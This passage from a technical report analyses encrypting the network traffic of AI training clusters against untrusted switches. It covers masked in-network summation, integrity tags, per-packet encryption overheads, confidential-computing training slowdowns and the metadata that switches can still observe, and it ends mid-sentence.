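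Even a worker that knows both keystreams cannot recover the 8, because the ciphertexts 3 and 0 also add up to 3 but decrypt to 10 and 12, whose 4-bit sum is 6. The switch also can't compute a valid check value for the new packet, so the receivers would drop it. The RDMA headers, which indicate where each value belongs, are normally encrypted too.

Copying is less of a problem, since a switch can duplicate ciphertext without decrypting it. But if each pair of endpoints has its own key, as in the usual form of IPsec, the other receivers can't decrypt their copies. With a group key, every receiver could decrypt the same ciphertext, although the connection and sequence numbers inside the packet would also have to be valid for all of them. Multicast can therefore work with an untrusted switch if the protocol is designed for it.

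### What an operator gives up by encrypting

Without help from switches, workers often run an all-reduce as a ring. Each of N workers divides its gradient of S bytes into N blocks. In the first N − 1 steps, the blocks travel around the ring and each worker adds its own values to the block it receives. In another N − 1 steps, the finished blocks travel around again so that everyone gets them. Each worker sends one block of S/N bytes per step, which comes to

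2(N − 1)/N × S

With a summing switch, each worker sends its gradient only once. For 64 workers with 10-gigabyte gradients and 800-gigabit network cards, each worker sends 10 gigabytes in 0.1 seconds with the switch, compared with 19.7 gigabytes in 0.197 seconds with a ring all-reduce. The switch is therefore 1.97 times as fast with 64 workers. It is 1.75 times as fast with 8 workers and no faster with two.

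Small messages can gain more, because delay matters most for them. A ring of 64 workers needs 126 sequential steps, while the tree needs only one trip up and one down. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) cites earlier systems in which in-network reduction cut latency by a factor of 3 to 18.

The effect on training is usually much smaller, since accelerators spend only part of their time waiting for the network. If they wait for a fraction c of each training step and the switch makes the all-reduce r times as fast, the whole step speeds up by a factor of

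1 / (1 − c + c/r)

With c = 20% and r = 1.97, this is 1.11. The SwitchML paper makes a similar estimate from recorded runs of eight models, with a perfectly efficient ring as the baseline. On a 10-gigabit network, the gains ranged from 1% to 80%. At 100 gigabits, the network limited the speed of only four of the eight models, which gained between 14% and 67%.

SwitchML's training speed-up of up to 5.5 times is well above the theoretical limit because real rings are less efficient than the ideal ring in the formula. In a test of communication alone, SwitchML was up to 2.9 times as fast as NVIDIA's standard library over RDMA and up to 9.1 times as fast as the same library over TCP. An operator with a well-tuned RDMA network shouldn't expect the larger figures.

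The more recent *EPIC* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open protocol for in-network collectives that works with ordinary RoCE network cards. On a testbed with programmable switches, the speedups were below a factor of two, with collectives up to 1.59 times as fast and training up to 1.38 times as fast. These are best cases, but a 38% gain in training speed is enough to make some operators hesitate to encrypt.

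Other operators would lose very little. An all-to-all only rearranges data, so a switch has nothing to add. Yuan and colleagues leave the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models to future work. The trend towards smaller number formats also makes summing switches less useful. Adding 64 signed 8-bit values can produce a result that needs 14 bits, so a switch has to send wider values up the tree than it received, or lose accuracy. As Hoefler and colleagues point out, a summing switch can save at most a factor of two, and sending values at twice the width cancels that saving. New number formats also appear faster than switch makers can design chips that can sum them.

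An alternative that fits well with encryption is to have the network cards do some of the work. A card in a ring can pass data to the next worker as it arrives, without writing it to memory and reading it back. This doesn't reduce network traffic, but it reduces the load on the memory and the accelerator. If the cards already do the encryption, they already hold the keys, so the trusted computing base stays the same.

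The loss may matter more on the scale-up network. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, explain that tensor parallelism, which splits single operations of a model across several accelerators, needs frequent collectives, and the computation cannot continue until they finish. In one example from Asad and Grunseid, a program that combines an all-reduce with the next step of the model's computation has to fall back to a version without multicast, because Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast through the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's software uses the same multicast memory for sums inside the switch, so confidential mode probably blocks those too. Asad and Grunseid's training and serving tests compare whole systems with confidential mode on and off, so they don't separate this loss from the overhead of encryption itself.

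### Giving the keys to the switch

An operator who wants both encryption and summing can let the switch decrypt the gradients, add them, and encrypt the total. The SwitchML researchers considered adding decryption hardware to switches but expected it to be costly. *INSIGHT* (2025), a survey of computing inside networks, notes that network devices typically cannot decrypt traffic.

Chrapek and colleagues object that every switch would need keys, because routes change dynamically and nobody knows in advance which switches a packet will cross. This is less of an obstacle in EPIC, where a central controller plans the tree before the collective starts, so only the switches in the tree would need keys. In a three-tier network of 64-port switches with 10,000 network cards, 32 on each leaf switch, one tree that reaches every card uses 313 leaf switches, 10 middle-tier switches and one root switch.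 That is 324 of the roughly 780 switches, and the rest can stay outside the trusted computing base.

That still leaves 324 devices to trust, including every leaf switch. As with MACsec, each one handles plaintext and could change the sum before encrypting it, so the operator would need attestation for all of them.

*NET-SA* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reveals less to the switch. It lets clients train a shared model through a central server without exposing their individual gradients. Each client hides its gradient with random numbers generated from a seed. It sends the seed to the switch, then encrypts the hidden gradient so that the switch can't read it and sends it to the server. The switch adds the seeds and passes on only their sum, which lets the server recover the sum of the gradients but no single gradient.

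If the switch gave the server the individual seeds, the server could uncover every client's gradient. Ren and colleagues trust the switch because a reputable internet provider runs it and only its administrator can change the program. Someone worried about malicious switch firmware would not accept either assurance.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

The switch can also add encrypted values without any key if the endpoints use a cipher that survives addition. The SwitchML researchers suggested one such cipher, Paillier, for which

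E(x) · E(y) = E(x + y)

where E is encryption. They left testing it to future work, and it has two serious drawbacks. The switch has to multiply very large numbers, and programmable switches cannot even do ordinary multiplication, according to Ren and colleagues. Paillier also at least doubles the size of the data, which cancels the saving from the switch.

HEAR, short for "homomorphically encrypted allreduce", avoids both problems by hiding each value with a random number called a mask. Call the workers 0 to P − 1. For each gradient value, they derive a sequence of masks F₀, F₁, …, F_{P−1} from shared keys. Worker i holds the value xᵢ and sends

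cᵢ = xᵢ + Fᵢ − Fᵢ₊₁

except for the last worker, which adds its own mask and subtracts nothing. When the switch adds all the cᵢ, every mask after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only F₀ is left, and all the workers can compute it.

In an example with three workers, the masks are F₀ = 9, F₁ = 4 and F₂ = 13. All arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17.

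| Worker | Value | Mask | Sent to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 − 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 − 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 2 |

The switch receives 8, 13 and 15, and returns 2. Each worker subtracts 9 and gets −7, which is 10 modulo 17. HEAR itself works modulo a power of two, such as 2³² for 32-bit integers, because computer arithmetic then wraps automatically.

The leftover mask F₀ is essential in a training cluster because it hides the total from the switch. SecAgg, an older method that Ren and colleagues describe, lets a central server remove all the masks, since the server is supposed to learn the total. In an all-reduce, a switch that learned the total gradient at every step would know exactly how the model was changing. If it also had a copy of the starting weights, it might be able to follow the whole training run.

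The workers must also use new masks for every all-reduce, so HEAR derives a new shared number before each one. Reusing masks would reveal how much a worker's gradient had changed, much as reusing a nonce in AES-GCM reveals how two messages differ. HEAR does not protect the workers from each other. In the example, worker 1 has both F₀ and F₁, so it could uncover worker 0's value if it obtained the 8 from the switch.

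For integers, HEAR gives exact results without making the data larger. Each worker stores six keys, however many workers there are. Chrapek and colleagues apply the masks in software on the CPU, so both the network cards and the switches stay outside the trusted computing base. They tested HEAR on a supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network, using up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines. Throughput was about 80% of what the same system achieved without encryption. In simulations, encryption made a training step 31% longer for ResNet-152, an image model whose only communication is all-reduce, and between 3% and 17.5% longer for three other models, including GPT-3.

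The tests compared HEAR with a conventional communication library, so these figures measure the overhead of masking and don't show how much a summing switch would help. Masking would also need more computing power on faster networks. After hand-tuning, one CPU core could encrypt 9 gigabytes per second, so an 800-gigabit-per-second network card would need about 11 cores for encryption alone. Chrapek and colleagues suggest that hardware could take over the encryption and run it during the training computation.

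*DPAR* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases a later secure all-reduce on differential privacy, which normally adds carefully measured noise to hide individual contributions. Unlike masks, which cancel out exactly, such noise usually stays in the result.

### The problem with floating-point values

Gradients are normally floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A large random mask can therefore destroy the value it is meant to hide. In bfloat16, for example, the representable numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so adding a mask of 1,000 to a gradient value of 0.5 gives 1,000, and subtracting the mask leaves zero.

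SwitchML already had to convert its values to integers because the switch could not add floating-point numbers, and the same conversion would work with masks. Each worker multiplies its values by a factor f and rounds them. With f = 100, the values 1.56 and 4.23 become 156 and 423. The switch adds these to get 579, and the workers divide by 100 to get the exact sum, 5.79. With f = 10, rounding introduces a small error, and the result is 5.8.

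For n workers whose values lie between −B and B, the error is at most n/f, and 32-bit sums cannot overflow as long as

f ≤ (2³¹ − n) / (nB)

With 64 workers and B = 1, f can be about 33.5 million, which keeps the error below 2 millionths. But if the gradients start as 16-bit numbers, converting them to 32-bit integers doubles the traffic and cancels nearly all of the switch's advantage. With 16-bit integers instead, f could be at most 511, and the sum could be off by as much as an eighth.

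Chrapek and colleagues also devised a method that works on floating-point numbers directly. The workers multiply by a random number r instead of adding one:

r·x₁ + r·x₂ = r·(x₁ + x₂)

The workers divide the total by r at the end, so they must all use the same r for a given position in the gradient, which weakens the protection. If r = 6 and two workers hold 0.5 and 1.25, they send 3 and 7.5. Anyone who controls the switch can divide 7.5 by 3 and learn that the second value is 2.5 times the first, without knowing either value. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the integer method, this method does not hide relationships between workers' values.

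HEAR's floating-point encryption also needs different hardware. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes FPISA, a program that lets a programmable switch do floating-point arithmetic. But HEAR's encrypted numbers have two extra exponent bits, and their exponents wrap around like the integers in the example, so a standard floating-point unit would add them incorrectly.

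### Altering the sum

Masks keep the switch from reading the gradients, but not from changing them. In the three-worker example, suppose the switch adds 4 to the sum and returns 6 instead of 2. The workers subtract 9 and get −3, which is 14 modulo 17. This is 4 more than the true total, but nothing looks wrong to the workers. If the switch knows the factor f, it can shift any value in the total gradient by any amount it chooses without knowing the value. An ordinary check value can't prevent this, because the switch is supposed to produce a new number that no worker has sent.

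The workers need a check that they can still verify after the addition. Chrapek and colleagues describe one. The workers share a secret number Z, and each also has a fresh secret number sᵢ for every value it sends. Along with cᵢ, worker i sends a tag

σᵢ = (sᵢ − cᵢ) / Z mod p

where p is a prime number, and division means multiplying by the inverse modulo p. The switch adds the ciphertexts to get c and the tags to get σ. The workers then verify that

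c + σZ = s₀ + s₁ + … + s_{P−1} mod p

In the example, p = 17. Let Z = 5 and the secret numbers be 11, 6 and 14. The tags are 4, 2 and 10, which add up to 16. The switch returns 2 as the sum of the data, so the workers compute 2 + 16 × 5 = 82, or 14 modulo 17. The secret numbers add up to 31, which is also 14 modulo 17, so they accept the sum. If the switch returns 6 instead of 2, they get 1 and reject it. To get a false sum accepted, the switch has to change the tag total to match, which it can't work out without Z. It could guess correctly one time in 17 here, but with a 64-bit prime the chance is negligible.

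However, adding a 64-bit tag to every 32-bit value triples the traffic, while a ring sends less than twice the size of the gradient. The table compares the options for 64 workers with 32-bit gradients, ignoring packet headers.

| Method | Each worker sends | Switch can read the gradients | Switch can alter the sum unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with end-to-end encryption | 1.97 S | No | No |
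| Switch decrypts, adds and encrypts | S | Yes | Yes |
| Switch adds masked integers | S | No | Yes |
| Switch adds masked integers and tags | 3 S | No | No |

On these numbers, a summing switch that can neither read nor alter the gradients is slower than no summing switch. The tags could in principle be much smaller, because one check can cover a whole block of values. The workers would agree on secret random coefficients, one for each position in the block. Each worker would multiply its values by the coefficients, add up the products modulo p, and send the result to the others over an ordinary encrypted connection. The same calculation on the switch's total should then equal the sum of the workers' results. A false total would have a 1 in p chance of passing, and the extra traffic would be one number per worker for thousands of gradient values.

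This would restore most of the bandwidth saving for 32-bit gradients, but it would require more computation and another exchange between the workers. HEAR's measurements don't include either kind of check.

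## What encryption costs in bandwidth, delay and training time

An operator who encrypts between endpoints can no longer use the switches to sum data, and the encryption itself adds overhead. The fourth premise of the argument for unverified switches is that this overhead is bearable.

Encryption lengthens every packet, and the hardware that does it may delay each packet or be slower than the port it serves. The operator mainly cares how much time accelerators lose waiting for data. Published slowdowns range from about 1% to a factor of more than 80, largely because researchers encrypted in different places and tested workloads with very different amounts of communication.

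### Extra bytes in every packet

Each protocol puts a header in front of the encrypted data and a 16-byte integrity check value after it. The totals differ mainly because of the headers:

- MACsec adds a tag of 8 or 16 bytes, for a total of 24 or 32.
- ESP, which IPsec uses, adds an 8-byte header, an 8-byte value for the nonce and a short trailer that pads the data to a multiple of four bytes. For an ordinary RoCE packet the trailer takes 4 bytes, so the total is 36. Tunnel mode adds another IP header, which is 20 bytes long in IPv4.
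- PSP adds a UDP header of 8 bytes and its own header of 16, for a total of 40.
- Ultra Ethernet's security layer, TSS, adds a header of 12 bytes, or 16 if the packet carries a separate source identifier. The total is 28 or 32.

The TSS sizes come from version 1.0.1 of the specification and still apply. Version 1.0.2 adds no new technical requirements, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026), and the consortium lists no change to these fields in version 1.0.3.

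If a packet has P bytes of payload and H bytes of other overhead, a security protocol that adds a bytes reduces the payload a full link can carry by

a / (P + H + a)

H is 98 bytes for a RoCE write that fits in one packet. This covers the Ethernet, IPv4, UDP and RDMA headers, the checksums, and the gap between Ethernet frames. Ultra Ethernet's headers have different lengths, but the table uses 98 bytes throughout to make the protocols comparable.

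| Protocol | Bytes added | Loss with 4,096-byte payload | Loss with 256-byte payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, short tag | 24 | 0.57% | 6.3% |
| MACsec, long tag | 32 | 0.76% | 8.3% |
| ESP, transport mode | 36 | 0.85% | 9.2% |
| ESP, tunnel mode over IPv4 | 56 | 1.3% | 13.7% |
| PSP | 40 | 0.94% | 10.2% |
| TSS | 28 | 0.66% | 7.3% |
| TSS with source identifier | 32 | 0.76% | 8.3% |

With full-sized packets, the choice of protocol has little effect on bandwidth. ESP in transport mode uses about 7 gigabits per second of an 800-gigabit card's capacity. Padding packets to disguise their sizes would add to this overhead.

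The extra bytes can reduce bandwidth further if the network's maximum packet size is too small. RoCE payloads come in fixed sizes, and the next one below 4,096 bytes is 2,048. Suppose the limit is 4,200 bytes, counted from the IP header. The unencrypted packet takes 4,156 bytes and fits, as does the 4,192-byte packet in ESP's transport mode. In tunnel mode the packet would be 4,212 bytes, so the card has to halve the payload, and the bandwidth loss rises from 1.3% to about 5%. Ultra Ethernet has the same constraint because its headers, payload and check value must fit in one packet. Raising the limit on every switch and card avoids the problem.

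### Which collectives send small packets

Gradient all-reduces usually fill their packets. PyTorch, a common training framework, collects gradients into large buckets before sending them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* reports 44 megabytes per all-reduce with default settings for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. A ring of 64 workers divides this into blocks of about 690 kilobytes, or 168 full packets each. The blocks shrink to little more than one packet only when the ring has thousands of workers.

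An all-to-all is more likely to produce small packets because each accelerator splits its data among all the others. If 4,096 accelerators each have 1 mebibyte to distribute, each partner gets 256 bytes. Mixture-of-experts models often send larger pieces, since the activations for one token can fill a packet or two, but they also exchange small messages about which tokens go where. Synchronisation signals and acknowledgements are small too, but they make up little of the total traffic.

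### How fast network cards encrypt

The clearest measurements of IPsec on network hardware come from Lawo, Abu Bakar and colleagues, in *Future Data Centers*. They set up an IPsec tunnel with 256-bit AES-GCM between two 100-gigabit DPUs and fed it from a VIAVI traffic generator. The DPUs did the encryption and decryption, and the researchers varied the packet size:

| Packet size in bytes | Throughput in gigabits per second |
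|---|---|
| 64 | 34 |
| 128 | 58 |
| 256 | 73 |
| 512 | 95 |
| 1,024 or more | 100 |

A 100-gigabit DPU can therefore encrypt large packets as fast as its port can send them. Lawo and colleagues published no unencrypted run for comparison, so some of the drop for small packets may come from a limit on how many packets the DPU can process per second, with or without encryption. The test used generated traffic instead of RDMA between accelerators. Three of the seven authors work at NVIDIA, which supplied the programming tools for the DPUs.

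They also replaced the keys every ten minutes or every 2³⁰ cipher blocks, depending on the setting. That many blocks hold 17 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit card sends in 1.4 seconds and an 800-gigabit card in 0.17 seconds. An operator who follows the stricter block limit needs a key exchange that runs in the background without delaying the data.

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported a less encouraging result in *CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance*, after testing a ConnectX-6 Dx card on one 100-gigabit port with 9,000-byte packets. With the card handling all the IPsec work, throughput stayed at 58 gigabits per second whether the server used 4 processor cores or 32, which suggests that the limit was in the card or its configuration. This is one person's test, and a different setting might have fixed the problem, but it shows that a card with IPsec hardware doesn't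 guarantee full speed.

Chelsio (2026) compared its own T7 card with a competitor's, NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, using the standard tool iperf3 with 64 and 128 connections spread over 32 IPsec tunnels. A card with a separate key for each of thousands of partners would need far more tunnels.

For faster hardware, buyers mostly have to rely on specifications. NVIDIA advertises IPsec (including IPsec over RoCE), TLS and MACsec on the ConnectX-7, which it sells with ports of up to 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* list a rate of 200 gigabits per second for cards with encryption hardware, and a server that already uses the encryption functions reaches that rate only after a firmware reset. That may not be the maximum, but an operator with a 400-gigabit card shouldn't assume that encryption will run at 400.

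Rambus claims 1.6 terabits per second for its Ultra Ethernet design, but its *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* cites no test for that rate. Inavolu and Hasan describe their MACsec encryption of RDMA traffic as "line-rate". The table compares the evidence for these rates.

| Hardware and protocol | Port speed | Encrypted rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-gigabit DPU, IPsec | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s with large packets | Measured by Lawo and colleagues, some of them from NVIDIA |
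| ConnectX-6 Dx, IPsec | 100 Gb/s | 58 Gb/s | One user's test |
| ConnectX-7 | Up to 400 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | NVIDIA's statement, no test cited |
| OCTEON DPU, MACsec | Not given | "Line-rate" | Inavolu and Hasan's slides, no throughput given |
| Rambus design, TSS | A design, not a card | 1.6 Tb/s | Rambus' claim, no test cited |

In Inavolu and Hasan's design, the DPU's Linux kernel builds the RDMA packets in software, and the data crosses PCIe into a second buffer on the DPU before it leaves. The MACsec circuit may well keep up with the port, but this slower path could limit the speed of the whole transfer.

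Independent tests of fast cards haven't shown how fast they encrypt packets. ServeTheHome reached 1.541 terabits per second with ConnectX-8 cards, but that figure is only for moving packets. Broadcom offers an 800-gigabit card, Thor Ultra, but its comparison of security options for scale-out networks, which includes PSP and TSS, gives no encrypted rate. Port speeds are still rising. Version 1.0.3 of the Ultra Ethernet specification adds signalling at 200 gigabits per second per lane, so eight lanes carry 1.6 terabits per second.

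### Encrypting on the CPU instead

Server processors have instructions for AES, but they need many cores to keep up with a fast network card. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which proposes an RDMA network card with built-in services such as encryption, compares its design with AES on an AMD EPYC processor, which encrypted large RDMA buffers at about 3.6 gigabytes per second. An 800-gigabit card sends up to 100 gigabytes per second, nearly 28 times as much. The researchers attribute part of the gap to how their software triggered the encryption, so the processor could encrypt faster.

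Asad and Grunseid found that a single core of a newer Intel processor peaks at about 13.9 gigabytes per second with 256-bit AES-GCM. At that rate, seven or eight cores could encrypt everything an 800-gigabit card sends, and as many again would have to decrypt what it receives. A large server can spare that many cores if the software can divide the work among them. NVIDIA's confidential computing software couldn't, and used one core per GPU for traffic between CPU and GPU. When Asad and Grunseid increased the number of threads from 1 to 16, throughput towards the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

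The slowdown from encryption depends as much on the structure of the software as on the cipher. Dang and Nguyen encrypt traffic between confidential virtual machines with a small program inside the operating system's kernel. This made jobs on distributed computing pipelines 6.1% slower than without encryption, while comparable systems that run as ordinary user programs made them 62% slower. Such programs generally have to pass data to and from the kernel, which takes time for every transfer.

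The 6.1% figure doesn't apply to gradient traffic. Dang and Nguyen's system spends 6 microseconds on each packet, while an 800-gigabit card sends a 4-kilobyte packet every 41 nanoseconds, so the system would need about 146 cores working in parallel to keep up. It also runs in the kernel, which RDMA bypasses. Dang and Nguyen's workloads evidently spent most of their time computing, or sent much less data than a training cluster does.

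### Delay

Encryption hardware on a network card should add little delay. AES-GCM can encrypt each part of a packet as it passes through, and sending ESP's 36 extra bytes takes less than half a nanosecond at 800 gigabits per second. The receiver can't verify the check value until the end of the packet arrives, but a RoCE card already waits that long for the ordinary checksum.

MACsec can add more delay, because the switches also verify packets. Many switches start forwarding a packet before all of it has arrived, but a switch that waits for the MACsec check value can't, which adds about 41 nanoseconds for a 4-kilobyte packet. Over the three switches between two servers in different groups, this comes to 123 nanoseconds. That is small next to a total delay of several microseconds, but end-to-end encryption avoids it.

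These are estimates from packet lengths. Lawo and colleagues measured how long the key exchange took but gave no figure for the delay of an encrypted packet. Tests on NVLink show that actual delays can be much longer than the time the cipher alone would need.

### Training with encrypted NVLink

Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell study of June 2026 has the most careful measurements of encrypted training. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with the same disks and GPUs, once with confidential computing and once without. Their company sells confidential computing, so it benefits from low overhead figures, but the paired runs and published configurations make the results easier to check than those of a typical vendor benchmark.

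They first measured NVLink traffic between four B200 GPUs:

| Test | Without encryption | With encryption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers by the GPU's copy hardware | – | – | 11% to 12% less bandwidth |
| Transfers by the GPU's compute units | – | – | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less bandwidth |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less bandwidth |
| Short write, median delay | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

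Asad and Grunseid label the losses for both collectives as 10%, but their bandwidth figures work out to losses of 16% for all-reduce and 13% for the other collective.

The delay for short writes may matter more than the bandwidth. In the additional 10.8 microseconds, a B200 could send nearly 10 megabytes over NVLink at full speed. The delay adds little to the time needed to transfer hundreds of megabytes, but it accounts for most of the time needed to transfer a few kilobytes. Asad and Grunseid expect mixture-of-experts models to slow down most, since they send many small pieces of data to their experts. They don't explain what causes the delay. A hardware cipher needs far less than 10 microseconds per packet, so the delay probably comes from setting up each protected transfer.

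They then trained models on all eight GPUs, using NVIDIA's Megatron software:

| Model | Time per step without | Time per step with | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A training run planned for 100 days would take 113 days in the bf16 (bfloat16) configuration and 124 days in the FP8 (8-bit) one. Some customers with sensitive data would accept that delay, but a company racing to release a model may not.

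Other overheads of confidential mode probably contributed to the slowdown, although Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted collectives. In their bandwidth figures, encryption makes an all-reduce take 18.6% longer (185 ÷ 156). For that alone to lengthen a step by 13%, the GPUs would have to wait for all-reduces during about 71% of a normal step, which is doubtful. The comparison is rough, since the bandwidth test used four GPUs and the training test eight. One other overhead is the time needed to start a piece of work on a GPU, which was 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 in a test with one GPU, and about 31 microseconds on a system with eight.

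In Asad and Grunseid's test, encryption added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step but only 1.85 seconds to the bf16 step, although they describe the collective traffic as unaffected by the number format. They argue that FP8 shortens the computation, so that communication makes up more of each step, but FP8 was slower than bf16 even without encryption. One possible reason for the larger increase is that this form of FP8 training has to track the largest values in the data. That can require many small exchanges between GPUs, and encryption would delay each one.

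None of these tests sent data between servers, so they don't directly measure the effect of encrypting scale-out traffic on network cards. An operator who encrypts only on the cards leaves NVLink and the GPU's commands unchanged and avoids the overhead in the table. Running confidential computing across servers incurs that overhead, plus the delay from the detour through the CPUs.

### The earlier results on Hopper

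Results for confidential training were much worse a year earlier. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, a 2025 study from the University of Southern California, reported that protecting the traffic between four H100 GPUs made training steps 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, these factors rose to 16 and 81.8.

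These results come from an emulation because NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for encrypted training across several GPUs. The researchers wrote their own programs to encrypt and authenticate the data on the GPUs' compute units. On a single GPU, their emulation came within 16% of real confidential computing for image models and within about 1.3% on average for language models. That test mainly checks traffic between the CPU and one GPU, so it is little evidence of how fast a GPU with dedicated encryption hardware could protect traffic to another GPU.

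The emulation does show how the number of operations can multiply the cost. In each of the 2(n − 1) steps of a ring all-reduce among n GPUs, every GPU encrypts one block and decrypts another. With k all-reduces per training step, it therefore performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations, if encryption and decryption each count as one. With four GPUs, the image model ResNet-50 needs 5 all-reduces and 60 operations. GPT-2-XL needs 142 all-reduces and 1,704 operations.

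Larger buckets reduce the number of transfers. When the researchers increased the size of each all-reduce from 44 to 430 megabytes, the number fell from 145 to 9. The overhead of protecting each transfer rose to 1.6 times its previous level, but the total overhead of encryption and authentication fell by 90%. The researchers report that training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as without protection. Their figures aren't fully consistent, since they also state that the larger buckets made training 7.31 times as fast, which would mean it still took 5.7 times as long. On two GPUs, the remaining slowdown was 62%.

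Fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed, also helped. The researchers measured a 21% slowdown with this method on two GPUs, when each training step used only five collectives.

### Why the slowdowns differ so much

Much of the difference in encryption overhead between Hopper and Blackwell comes from where the encryption runs. In the Hopper emulation, the GPUs' compute units had to encrypt gradients as well as train the model. Blackwell encrypts in dedicated hardware, and its collectives lost only 13% to 16% of their bandwidth. A network card also encrypts in separate hardware, so its overhead should be closer to Blackwell's if its encryption engine can run at the port's full speed.

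The other factor is how much communication the computation hides. Training software sends gradients while the GPU is still computing others, so a longer transfer doesn't always make the step longer. Suppose the GPU computes for C milliseconds while the network is busy for N milliseconds, and encryption makes transfers take k times as long. If the two can overlap completely, the step takes

max(C, k × N)

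With C = 100 and N = 40, transfers that take 1.2 times as long finish in 48 milliseconds, and the step still takes 100 milliseconds. If transfers take three times as long, they finish in 120 milliseconds, which makes the step 20% longer. If they take 25 times as long, the step takes a full second. For GPT-2-XL, communication took at most 2.6% of an unprotected step, but the emulated encryption slowed communication enough to make it the largest part of the step time.

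Tensor parallelism leaves less room for overlap, because the computation has to wait for each collective. Asad and Grunseid saw this effect during inference, where the slowdown with tensor parallelism grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For another model, without tensor parallelism in its attention layers, the slowdown fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so only the directions of the trends can be compared. In another configuration, the slowdown was 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048, because the exchange that causes the slowdown happens while the model reads the prompt. A small slowdown for a chatbot therefore doesn't imply a small slowdown in training.

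The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for encryption on network cards, assuming accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for the scale-out network. If the card encrypts at full port speed and the only overhead is the 36 bytes ESP adds to each full-sized packet, a step becomes about 0.2% longer. If the card encrypts at 58% of its port speed, like the ConnectX-6 Dx in the forum user's test, those transfers take 1.72 times as long. The step then becomes at least 14% longer, and more if transfers that used to finish during computation now continue after it ends.

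The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the card, and an operator should measure the encrypted rate before buying thousands of them. This measurement needs care because previous programs can leave the GPU in a bad state. That made one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs show a slowdown of 16% for a workload whose real slowdown was 2%, so they restarted the machine before each of the runs they report.

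## What a switch can learn from encrypted traffic

Switches need to read the destination of each encrypted packet to forward it, and they can also record its length and arrival time. The fifth premise of the argument for unverified switches is that this information is harmless, or that the endpoints can hide it. Traffic analysis, which means inferring facts from this information, works well on training clusters because their traffic repeats almost exactly with every training step.

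### What each protocol leaves readable

None of the end-to-end protocols hides packet lengths or timing in normal use. They differ in which header fields stay readable:

| Protocol | Addresses | Values for choosing a route | Other readable fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec, transport mode | Both servers | SPI, or a UDP source port if the sender adds a UDP header | Packet counter for each association |
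| IPsec, tunnel mode | The two ends of the tunnel | The same | The same |
| PSP | Both servers | UDP source port | SPI and nonce; part of the inner packet if the operator sets a crypt offset |
| Ultra Ethernet's TSS | Both servers | UDP source port | Domain number, epoch and packet counter; transport headers if the operator leaves them unencrypted |

A TSS domain usually covers one training job, so the domain number in each packet links it to that job. If a card spreads its packets over 16 routes, a switch on one route receives only about a sixteenth of them. But the switch can subtract two TSS packet counter values, read a few seconds apart, to find how many packets the card sent over all the routes in that time. The IPsec counter gives the same total for one pair of cards. PSP has no such counter, but its clock-based nonce indicates when the card sent the packet, even if the packet then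 waited in a queue.

Readable transport headers would let a switch tell apart the connections between two cards and, for an RDMA write, read the length of the whole transfer.

### From packets to the layout of a job

Suppose an operator trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 256 servers. Each server has eight accelerators, and each accelerator has its own 800-gigabit network card. The operator divides the work in three ways:

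- Data parallelism keeps 64 copies of the model, called replicas. They process different training data and all-reduce their gradients at the end of each step.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the layers of each replica into four stages, which pass activations forward and gradients back.
- Tensor parallelism splits each stage among the eight accelerators of one server. Its traffic stays on NVLink, so the scale-out switches never carry it.

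Each card therefore communicates with very few others. It exchanges activations with the neighbouring stages of its own replica, and gradients with the cards in the same position in other replicas, usually in a ring. An observer who sees only the addresses can find 32 rings of 64 cards and so learn that there are 64 replicas of 32 cards each.

The large bursts of gradients come once per step, so the interval between them is the step time. If the step time is five seconds and each accelerator can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster can perform about 10¹⁹ operations in a step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one step can process at most 24 million tokens. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would process about 10 million.

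Pipeline traffic hints at the model's architecture. The amount of data passed between stages is the number of tokens in the batch times the model's width times the bytes per value. For 4,096 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 2-byte values, this is 67 megabytes. The observer sees only the product, but few combinations are plausible because designers tend to choose round numbers.

### Tools that reconstruct jobs from flow records

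Cloud providers already use traffic analysis to find faults in jobs whose settings they can't see. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that has run on a commercial training platform since October 2024. It uses flow records from the switches, which list each flow's start time, source, destination, size, duration and the switches it crossed. The system works in five steps:

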